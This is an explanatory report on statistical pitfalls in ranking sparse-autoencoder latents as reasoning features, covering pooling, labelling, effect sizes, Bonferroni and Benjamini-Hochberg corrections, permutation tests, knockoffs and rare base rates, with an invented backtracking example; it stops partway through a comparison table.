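# Statistical pitfalls in searching sparse-autoencoder dictionaries for reasoning-related features

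## How a search for reasoning features is carried out

Many recent language models write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. In the trace, a model may set up a problem, try a method, drop it, try another and check the result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, want to know which parts of a model are responsible for these steps. A popular method is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks the model's internal activity into tens of thousands of separate units, and then rank those units by how strongly their activity is associated with labels on the text.

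The top-ranked units are candidates. A candidate is a "reasoning feature" only if it tracks a kind of reasoning step, not just the words used to express it, and contributes to that step. Many candidates don't meet both conditions. A unit can rank highly because it responds to the word "wait", because the labels are wrong, or by chance.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons and so spreads each feature over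 many neurons.

An SAE tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The encoder turns the vector $x$, with $n$ numbers, into a much longer list $f(x)$ with $m$ numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

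ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the $m$ entries of $f(x)$ is a latent, and the value $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ at that token. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's direction in the model's activation space. An SAE's latents make up its dictionary.

Nothing so far makes the list sparse. The classic remedy is a penalty, so that training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

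The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activation, which pushes most latents to zero at most tokens. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also shrinks activations that ought to be large, so Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, use a top-k rule instead. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero, and the training loss is the reconstruction error alone. They lower $k$ from 200 to 20 early in training.

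Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers. On average, about 85 latents, or 0.13% of the dictionary, are active at each token. The reconstruction accounts for 84.2% of the variance in the activations, and no search through these latents can find anything in the other 16%.

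Some dictionaries are far smaller. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use 2,048 latents in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* because they expect reasoning behaviors to be less complex than language as a whole. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses between 5 and 50, so that the latents capture the main differences between reasoning sentences rather than incidental detail of language. Dictionary size also affects the statistics, because each additional latent adds another chance of a coincidence.

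### From tokens to sentences

A latent has an activation at every token, but "this sentence backtracks" is a statement about a whole sentence. Someone has to reduce the twenty or so activations in a sentence to one number, a step known as pooling. The two common choices are the maximum and the mean:

$$a_i^{\max} = \max_t f_i(x_t), \qquad a_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t),$$

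where $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens.

The choice between maximum and mean pooling can reverse a ranking of latents. For example, in a 20-token sentence, latent A might have activation 6 at the word "Wait" and zero everywhere else, while latent B has activation 0.5 at every token. A ranks higher by maximum activation (6 versus 0.5), but B ranks higher by mean activation (0.5 versus 0.3). Maximum pooling therefore tends to favor latents that respond to single words, which is a drawback when the aim is to find features of reasoning rather than of particular words.

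*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a feature's maximum activation over the tokens of a text, to reduce the influence of text length and repeated words. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean over all tokens.

Some methods avoid pooling. Zhang and colleagues train their SAE only on the model's activations at the delimiter tokens between steps. This gives one activation per latent per step, but it assumes that a single token's activations capture the relevant information about the step. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) instead trains an autoencoder to reconstruct a whole reasoning step from the preceding context and a sparse vector, so its latents describe steps directly.

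### The search and its labels

A search begins with a model's reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, collected theirs by having a small reasoning model answer 500 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The researcher splits the traces into sentences, labels each one, and runs the text through the model and the SAE to get every latent's pooled activation in every sentence. The researcher then computes a search score for every latent in the dictionary, which measures how closely the latent's activations follow the labels, and keeps the highest-scoring latents (20 in one study, 100 or 200 in others).

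The researcher then reads the passages that activate each surviving latent most strongly, looks for what they have in common and gives the latent a name, such as "self-correction". A language model often does the reading. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), GPT-4o receives the ten text chunks that activate a latent most strongly, plus ten random chunks that do not activate it, and returns a short description of the difference. Because this description is based on the latent's strongest activations, it may not fit the hundreds of weaker ones that also went into the search score.

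Everything in the ranking depends on the labels, and these come from three quite different sources.

The easiest way to label reasoning steps is with a list of words or phrases. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with formal solutions to the same problems, picked ten expressions typical of the traces, and looked for latents that are active around them. The expressions listed in their preprint are "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". Such expressions are cues that often accompany a reasoning step. Anyone can reproduce the labels exactly, but they mark the cue and not the step, so a ranking based on them cannot distinguish a latent for reconsidering from a latent for the word "wait".

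The second source is a contrast between two bodies of text. Ma and colleagues compare traces from a reasoning dataset with general web text from the Pile, and label each passage by the collection it comes from, so no one has to judge individual sentences. But the two collections also differ in other ways, including subject, tone and the amount of mathematics. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses a tighter contrast that holds the subject fixed, presenting the same school mathematics problems with and without worked examples of step-by-step solutions. Li and colleagues also use a tighter contrast, comparing a verbal and a symbolic account of the same solution, both written by GPT-4.1. Even a tight contrast, though, finds latents for a kind of text rather than for a particular step within it.

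To find features for particular kinds of reasoning step, researchers label the steps, usually with a language model. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 one step at a time and had it label each as reflection, backtracking or other. Their prompt limits "backtracking" to steps that explicitly retract or pivot and propose a different strategy. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses six labels and defines backtracking more loosely, as a decision by the model to change its approach. A sentence like "This is getting nowhere, I should stop here" plausibly fits the looser definition but not the stricter one, so two searches for "the backtracking latent" may target different sentences.

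A single study can use more than one of these sources. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to identify backtracking in 300 traces, and separately measures backtracking as the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm".

### An invented search

The following example is invented and keeps the same numbers throughout the report. A team wants to find latents for backtracking in one dictionary of 65,536 latents, trained on one layer of a reasoning model. It ranks the latents using a search set of 200 traces with 100 sentences each, or 20,000 sentences in all. Of these, 400 truly backtrack, which is a base rate of 2%, or an average of two sentences per trace.

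In practice, a team never sees the true list of 400. It has only the annotator's labels, which may miss some of the 400 and wrongly include others. The definitions below assume that the labels are perfect.

### Search scores and p-values

Suppose one latent is active in 120 of the 400 backtracking sentences (30%) and in 196 of the 19,600 others (1%). For simplicity, let its pooled activation be 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise.

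The Pearson correlation $r$ between the pooled activations and the labels (1 for backtracking, 0 for the rest) is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Here $r = 0.33$. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* ranks latents by this correlation, but its label is whether the trace led to a correct answer, and its SAE works on text embeddings from a separate model rather than the reasoning model's activations.

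Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two group means in units of their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}}.$$

Subscript 1 marks the backtracking sentences and subscript 0 the others; $\bar{a}$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of sentences. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The example latent has $d = 2.46$, which looks very large.

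The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the activation works as a detector of backtracking sentences. The ROC curve plots the share of backtracking sentences above a threshold against the share of other sentences above it, for every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a random backtracking sentence has a higher activation than a random other sentence, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example latent reaches only 0.645 because 70% of the backtracking sentences have zero activation and tie with nearly all the other sentences.

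So the same latent looks huge, moderate or weak depending on the score. $d$ and $r$ also depend on the mix of sentences. In a sample with equal numbers of backtracking and other sentences, and the latent just as active in each kind as before, $d$ falls from 2.46 to 0.87 and $r$ rises from 0.33 to 0.40, while the AUC does not change. $d$ is large in the full set because 98% of the sentences do not backtrack and the latent is almost always inactive in them, which makes the pooled standard deviation tiny. A $d$ from a balanced contrast is therefore not comparable with a $d$ from rare step labels.

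Any of these scores can differ from its neutral value by chance. To assess this, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, here that the latent's activation is unrelated to the label. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In a large sample, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. With 20,000 independent sentences, a correlation of just 0.02 has a p-value of about 0.005, but in this search it corresponds to a $d$ of 0.14, less than what counts as a small effect.

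A p-value of 0.005 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 0.5% chance of being true. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that a latent is related to the label, not that it represents reasoning. If backtracking sentences often contain "wait", then a latent that responds only to "wait" has a real relation to the label, and collecting more data will not make the result insignificant.

### Where the search can go wrong

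- Among 65,536 latents, some score high by luck.
- Backtracking is rare, so a latent with a good score can still be active mostly in sentences that do not backtrack.
- Sentences from the same trace resemble one another, and 20,000 of them carry less information than 20,000 independent ones.
- The annotator mislabels sentences, perhaps because it goes by cues.
- If one language model both labels the sentences and judges the candidates, its errors can pass for confirmation.
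- Researchers who try many layers, scores and pooling rules and report the best result overstate it.
- Top examples can suggest a theme to a reader even after someone has shuffled the labels.
- A latent may respond to the wording of a step and not to the step.
- A latent may track the step faithfully while the model's behavior does not depend on it.

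## Chance findings when tens of thousands of latents are tested

Suppose that none of the 65,536 latents in the invented search has anything to do with backtracking. Each latent still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so the team should expect 0.05 × 65,536 ≈ 3,277 "significant" latents. This expected number is the same even if the latents are correlated, as long as each p-value is accurate.

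In practice the team looks only at the top of the ranking, so what matters more is how good the luckiest null latent looks.

### The best score that luck produces

Divide a latent's correlation with the label by its standard error and call the result $z$. For a null latent in a large sample, $z$ roughly follows the standard normal distribution. Among $m$ null latents, the expected number with $|z|$ above some value $t$ is

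$$m \cdot 2\,(1-\Phi(t)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $m$ = 65,536 this number falls to 1 at $t \approx 4.3$. The largest $|z|$ averages about 4.45, and in nine searches out of ten it lies between 4.1 and 4.9.

The standard error of a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent observations, so chance correlations tend to be larger in smaller samples. The team has 20,000 labels if each sentence has its own label, but only 200 if each label applies to a whole trace, such as whether the final answer is correct. Averaging over more sentences per trace does not increase that number.

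| | 20,000 independent sentences | 200 independent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the best null latent | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| The same as Cohen's $d$ | 0.22 (2% base rate) | 0.65 (half the answers correct) |

The candidate from the invented search has a correlation of 0.33. With 20,000 independent sentences, that is more than 45 standard errors from zero, too far to be explained by chance. With 200 traces, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large somewhere in the dictionary in roughly one search out of ten. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* ranks latents against whole-trace correctness, and searches of this type need many more traces than the sentence count would suggest.

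These figures assume that observations are independent, but sentences from the same trace are not. They also assume independent latents, which matters less. Even if the 65,536 latents were equivalent to only 10,000 independent ones, the largest $|z|$ under the null would still average 4.0.

The normal approximation is a bigger worry, because many latents fire rarely. If a latent is active in just three of the 20,000 sentences, and two of those three happen to be backtracking sentences, its correlation is 0.057 and its $z$ is 8, which is practically impossible under the normal approximation. The true probability of two or more hits out of three is about 0.0012, so a dictionary with 10,000 such latents would contain about 12 such results by chance. For these latents, the team needs exact probabilities or a minimum number of active sentences, fixed before anyone looks at the labels.

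### The Bonferroni correction

The oldest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. For the invented search, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, or 4.94 standard errors. This keeps the probability of any false finding at 5% or less because, as *Introduction to Random Fields* (2020) shows for brain images, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum over 65,536 null latents is 0.05.

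That argument does not depend on how the latents relate to one another, so the guarantee holds however they are correlated, though correlation makes the correction stricter than necessary. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* gives the example of two methods that are secretly the same. Including both adds no information but makes the criterion harder to meet. The same happens in an SAE dictionary, because latents are often near-duplicates.

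The correlation needed to pass the Bonferroni threshold reliably depends on the number of observations. With 20,000 independent sentences, a latent whose true correlation is 0.041 has an 80% chance of passing. With 200 traces, the true correlation has to be about 0.39 for the same chance. Bonferroni correction therefore mostly misses very weak correlations when the labels are on sentences, but it can miss moderate ones when the labels are on whole traces.

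The team may leave latents that never fire on the search set out of the count. Such a latent has zero activation everywhere, so its correlation is undefined and it cannot be a false finding, and the decision to exclude it uses only the activations, not the labels. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) corrected for the full dictionary size although most of its latents never fired on the test videos, which is safe but stricter than it has to be. The difference is usually small. If 25,000 of the 65,536 latents were silent, excluding them would lower the threshold from 4.94 to 4.85 standard errors. The team may not, however, drop latents because they show little relation to the label and then correct only for the rest.

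### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A team that plans to study many candidates may tolerate a few false ones. It can then use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any error. The team sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and accepts the $k$ latents with the smallest p-values.

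Here it is for ten latents with $\alpha$ = 0.05:

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Limit $k \times 0.005$ | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.570 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.840 | 0.050 | no |

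The last "yes" is at rank 5, so the procedure accepts the first five latents, including the fourth, even though its p-value is above the limit for its rank. Six latents would pass without correction, and only one would pass with Bonferroni. In the full dictionary, a search that yields 100 discoveries has a p-value cutoff of 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times the Bonferroni cutoff.

Interpretability researchers have used the procedure for years. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), for example, applies it to p-values for groups of neurons.

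Correlation between latents limits which corrections are valid. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that Bonferroni is valid under any dependence, while Benjamini-Hochberg requires positive dependence between the tests. Positive dependence cannot be assumed in a top-k SAE, because only a fixed number of latents can be active at once and one latent's activation can exclude another's. The Benjamini-Yekutieli variant drops this requirement by dividing $\alpha$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, a sum that equals 11.7 for the invented dictionary.

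Even when the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds, a single dataset can produce many false findings, because the false discovery rate is an average over possible datasets. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on thousands of biological datasets in which every null hypothesis was true. With correlated features, it reported nothing in more than 95% of the methylation datasets, but in the rest it sometimes reported up to about 20% of all features. In metabolite data, with only about 65 features, the figure reached about 85%.

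A search that returns 300 latents for backtracking is not necessarily stronger evidence than one that returns three, because the 300 may be similar latents that all reflect the same coincidence. Kanduri and colleagues suggest checking how correlated the hits are with one another, and shuffling the labels many times to see how often a list that long appears by chance. They recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure as a compromise, since it made large batches of false findings rarer and smaller but missed some more real effects.

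### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling can also replace the formulas altogether. To run a permutation test on the largest score, the team:

1. computes the search score of every latent with the real labels;
2. shuffles the labels, recomputes all 65,536 scores and writes down only the largest;
3. repeats the shuffle, say, 1,000 times;
4. accepts the latents whose real scores exceed 95% of the recorded maxima.

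Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so every shuffle preserves the correlations between latents. If many latents are near-duplicates, the maxima are lower than they would be for the same number of independent latents, and the threshold is lower too. Latents that never activate don't affect the threshold, because they show no association with the labels in any shuffle.

With $B$ shuffles, the p-value for the largest score $T$ is

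$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T\}}{1 + B},$$

where $T^{(b)}$ is the largest score in shuffle $b$. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses this formula for a search over a model's layers. The added 1 rules out a p-value of zero, which, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, no finite number of shuffles can justify. Testing each latent separately against the Bonferroni threshold would take at least 1.3 million shuffles. The test on the maximum needs only a thousand or so.

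The shuffle has to move labels between whole traces. If each trace has a single label, the team shuffles the 200 trace labels. If each sentence has its own label, the team can give each trace's complete sequence of 100 labels to another trace. This preserves both the clusters of backtracking sentences and their tendency to occur at certain points in a trace. Shuffling all 20,000 sentence labels freely would break up the clusters and make the shuffled maxima too small.

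In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran such a test on a dictionary of about 32,000 latents for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They compared the model's answers to introspective questions, keeping only those that used a typical philosophical vocabulary, with its answers to practical requests such as recipes. The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43, and none came close to 31.55.

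Their shuffles moved individual answers, though, and the roughly 4,000 answers came from only 40 prompts. Shuffling whole prompts would have given larger maxima. A 22-fold gap may well be too large for this to explain, but the reported p-value of under 0.005 doesn't establish that. The result is also unsurprising, because hardly anyone would have believed the idea it rules out, that the dictionary responds the same way to talk of consciousness and talk of tomato soup.

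They also found that the choice of score matters. When they standardized the differences by their spread across latents, the largest score was higher with random labels than with real ones, because the spread under random labels is mostly noise and very small. Correlations have a related problem in the invented search. Latents that fire in only three sentences would increase the shuffled maxima from about 0.03 to 0.06 or more, which would raise the threshold for every other latent. Requiring a minimum number of active sentences solves this too.

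### Knockoffs

A correlation search looks at each latent by itself. If two latents both track backtracking and one is almost a copy of the other, both score high. Model-X knockoffs let a researcher test something stricter: whether a latent carries information about the label that the rest of the latents don't. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, write the null hypothesis as

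$$X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j},$$

meaning that latent $j$ and the label $Y$ are independent once all the other latents are known.

The researcher makes a fake copy, or knockoff, of every latent without looking at the labels. The copies have to be so good that swapping any latent with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all latents and copies unchanged. This property is called exchangeability. The researcher then fits one model that predicts the label from the originals and the copies together, and subtracts the importance of each copy from that of its original:

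$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

Here $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the two coefficients. A latent that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so its $W_j$ is positive or negative with equal probability. The number of latents with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many useless latents have $W_j \ge t$. For a target false discovery rate $q$, the researcher picks the smallest $t$ with

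$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and selects every latent with $W_j \ge t$.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The labels came from 4,096 sentences in SST-2, a collection of movie-review sentences marked positive or negative. That is too few sentences to estimate how 32,768 latents vary together, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. Enkhbayar drew their copies from a multivariate normal distribution with the same estimated covariances, and measured importance using a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

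At a target rate of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed. Their $W$ averaged 0.363, compared with 0.011 for the rest. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlation.

It's a sensible method to try, but the conclusions go well beyond the evidence.

Many SAE latents are exactly zero in most sentences; the third-ranked latent in the study is active in only 5.2% of them. The study draws the copies from a normal distribution, which practically never produces an exact zero, so such a latent is easy to tell from its copy and exchangeability fails. The guarantee requires the right distribution for the latents, and the study uses a normal one instead, although Enkhbayar writes at one point that the guarantee requires no assumption of normality.

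It is unclear how much harm this does. Barber and colleagues proved that the excess in the false discovery rate is limited by the error in estimating each variable's distribution given the others, so a good approximation is enough. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply in a debate about knockoffs in genetics, describes them as "typically quite robust". But *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) reports that normal copies "fail, and quite spectacularly" on heavy-tailed data and on sparse variables, and the latter are closer to SAE latents. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) proves that normal copies can still work for some heavy-tailed data, but the proof requires, among other things, that $p \log n$ become small relative to $\sqrt{n}$, for $p$ variables and $n$ observations. In Enkhbayar's study, $p \log n$ is about 4,260 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 64.

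To check error control directly, *Deep Knockoffs* recommends keeping the real variables, simulating labels that depend on a few known ones, running the whole procedure many times and counting the false selections. With SAE latents this would take little effort, and it would show whether the promised 10% false discovery rate holds. *When Knockoffs fail* (Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a classifier to detect swaps between originals and copies. Blain and colleagues found that copies drawn from a normal distribution often fail when variables depend strongly on one another, and that copies built by predicting each variable from all the others restored error control in their simulations. For data that are mostly zeros, *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) builds copies from distributions that allow for extra zeros.

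Filtering to the 512 most active latents doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't inflate the error rate. But it discards 98% of the dictionary, starting with the latents that are least often active. That may be acceptable for sentiment, which is present in nearly every movie review. A latent that detected backtracking perfectly, however, would be active in only 2% of sentences, so the filter would probably remove it before the test. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important latents.

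A latent that responds to the word "wonderful" counts as a true discovery here because it predicts positive reviews, although it may represent only that word. Selection shows that a latent helps predict the label but, as Enkhbayar concedes in the discussion of limitations, it doesn't show that the model uses the latent to judge sentiment.

The "75% noise" figure has a similar problem, because a latent can fail when it adds nothing, when the test is too weak, or when a near-duplicate already carries the same information. The figure isn't unreasonable. Of the 512 values of $W$, 180 were zero or negative. A useless latent is equally likely to have a positive or negative $W$, so there should be at most about 360 useless latents, or 70%. But "useless" here means only that a latent adds nothing to the other 511, and some of these latents may still track sentiment well.

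Negative values of $W$ are expected from useless latents, and the method uses them to estimate the error rate, so they don't support Enkhbayar's description of the latents with the most negative $W$ as "actively misleading". The target rate of 0.1 limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, but the study drew one set of random copies with one seed, so more than 10% of these 129 discoveries could be false.

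Two further figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study sorted the latents by $W$ and then compared them on $W$. The selected latents' average $W$ is 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among the others, and Cohen's $d$ between the groups is 1.79. Splitting pure noise from a normal distribution at the top quarter gives a ratio of 2.0 and a $d$ of at least 2.5.

Enkhbayar measured the classifier's 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences used to fit it, and attributes that accuracy to the selected latents in one place and to all 512 latents plus their copies in another. An ordinary least-squares fit with 1,024 random predictors would get about 72% of 4,096 random labels right on its own training data. The classifier's penalty lowers that figure, but finding out how much of the 77.4% is real would require testing the classifier on new sentences.

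### When everything is significant

All these corrections limit false positives due to chance, and chance differences shrink as the sample grows. Many searches use tokens rather than sentences, which gives them large samples. For a latent that is active in 1% of ordinary text, the table shows how often it must be active in backtracking text, at a 2% base rate, to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 65,536 latents.

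| Independent observations | Smallest correlation that passes | Activity in backtracking text |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.035 | 3.5% |
| 2 million | 0.0035 | 1.25% |
| 200 million | 0.00035 | 1.025% |

A latent that fires in 1.25% of backtracking text and 1% of other text is useless as a backtracking feature, but with 2 million independent observations the difference is significant even under the strictest correction in common use. Almost every latent is slightly correlated with almost every label through topic, sentence length or position in the trace, so with enough data nearly the whole dictionary becomes significant even after correction.

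In their video study, Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich tested whether directions in a model's activation space carry information about motion. They first tried the test on artificial activations for which they knew the answer. It flagged all 20 of the random directions in which motion made up only about 0.006% of the squared length. In one real model, it flagged 92% of the coordinate axes. All of these directions may carry some motion information, but when so many are flagged, the test does little to distinguish between them. Erasing the directions of flagged SAE latents from three models did not consistently reduce accuracy on a video task more than erasing those of unflagged latents.

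The obvious response is to report effect sizes and set a minimum in advance. The invented team could decide before the search to ignore any latent with an AUC below 0.6, however small its p-value. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* takes a similar approach when few distinct shuffles exist, treating the permutation test only as support for an effect-size threshold fixed beforehand.

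A latent that only detects the word "wait" may still have a large effect size. To rule it out, the team needs a better null hypothesis, such as "no relation to the label beyond what the word explains". They can test this by shuffling labels among sentences that contain "wait" and, separately, among those that don't. A latent that only detects the word scores about as well after the shuffle as before, so it fails the test. *Excess Separability* takes a similar approach, subtracting a nuisance baseline's accuracy from that of its probe.

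Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich built their null into their test videos. They randomized the starting position of the single white ball in each video so that a latent responding only to the ball's position has, on average, no covariance with its motion. As a check, they ran the test on DINOv2, which processes one image at a time and cannot represent motion, and the test flagged none of the 6,144 latents. The same principle applies to text, although text is harder to control. Other researchers take their null from networks with random weights.

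### Does an exploratory search need a correction?

Many researchers would object that a search only generates candidates. Later tests will weed out the bad ones, so why correct at this stage?

Correcting for multiple tests changes the significance cutoff but not the order of the p-values, so the top 20 latents are the same with or without it. If the team retests those 20 on an equally large set of fresh traces, it has to correct for 20 tests instead of 65,536, and the threshold drops from 4.94 to 3.02 standard errors. With whole-trace labels, a true correlation of 0.27 then has an 80% chance of passing, whereas a single corrected search would require a true correlation of 0.39 for the same chance.

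But a relevant latent must first rank in the top 20. With 200 trace labels and no latent truly correlated with them, the twentieth-best latent still has a correlation of about 0.25. A latent with a true correlation of 0.2 will therefore often rank below latents that correlate only by chance, and be left out of all later tests.

A ranking always returns candidates, so even if the dictionary contains no latent for backtracking, the team still gets 20 and may spend weeks on them. Kanduri and colleagues make the same point about biology, where follow-up costs money, causes delay and is sometimes impossible. A permutation test on the largest score takes little effort by comparison, and the team can use it to check beforehand whether its best candidate is better than chance. Exploration can also be combined with error control. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026)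 adds a relative of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to language-model agents that search for unusual behaviors in other models.

An uncorrected search is fine if the follow-up uses new traces, counts every candidate that entered it, and applies a test that a latent selected by chance would fail. Often, however, researchers follow up by reading the sentences from the search set that activate each candidate most strongly. A latent that ranked highly because it happened to fire in a few backtracking sentences will easily pass that test, since those are the sentences they read.

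## Rare step types and sentences that are not independent

The thresholds so far treat the 20,000 sentences in the invented search as independent observations, and they test only whether a latent is related to backtracking at all. Both are problems when the label is rare. Only 400 of the sentences backtrack, so a latent can be strongly related to backtracking and still fire mostly on sentences that don't backtrack. Several of those 400 may also come from the same moment of doubt in one trace.

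### How rare reasoning steps are

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had GPT-4o label each sentence in a reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems. The shares of six of their eight categories were:

| Type of sentence | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Active computation | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | 20.1% |
| Plan generation | 15.5% |
| Uncertainty management, including backtracking | 14.0% |
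| Problem setup | 2.4% |
| Final answer | 0.7% |

Backtracking alone must make up less than 14% of sentences, since its category also includes expressions of confusion. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a language model to count backtracking sentences in the traces of 12 open models. On science questions and law-school admission puzzles, the averages ranged from 0.8 to 7.0 per trace, or 0.3 to 2.1 per 1,000 tokens. If a sentence has about 20 tokens, that is roughly 0.6% to 4% of sentences, so the invented 2% is realistic.

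The base rate also depends on which traces the team collects. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* found a higher share of backtracking in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, score every line of 6,000 of its own traces for backtracking, using problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. In the last twentieth of a trace, 1.0% to 1.7% of lines scored above a moderate threshold when the final answer was correct, compared with 5.0% to 9.9% when it was wrong.

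### What a 2% base rate does to each score

Suppose another latent is active in 90% of the backtracking sentences and 5% of the rest. Its AUC is 0.925, which looks excellent. But it is active in 360 of the 400 backtracking sentences and 980 of the 19,600 others, so only 27% of those 1,340 sentences backtrack.

That 27% is the latent's precision. Its recall is the share of backtracking sentences in which it is active, here 90%. With base rate $\pi$, recall $T$ and activity rate $F$ in the other sentences,

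$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If 2% of sentences are backtracking, there are 49 other sentences for every backtracking one. A latent with 90% recall then reaches 50% precision only if it is active in at most 1.8% of the other sentences.

The table compares this latent with the candidate from the earlier sections, a broad latent that fires on every backtracking sentence, a narrow latent that fires only on backtracking sentences, and a rule that never fires. All activations are 0 or 1.

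| | Active sentences | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | AUC | Average precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | undefined | 0% | 98.0% | 0.50 | 0.02 | undefined |
| Earlier candidate | 316 | 38% | 30% | 97.6% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 90% / 5% latent | 1,340 | 27% | 90% | 94.9% | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Broad latent | 2,000 | 20% | 100% | 92.0% | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
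| Narrow latent | 40 | 100% | 10% | 98.2% | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Accuracy, the share of sentences classified correctly, is useless here. The rule that never fires beats every latent except the narrow one.

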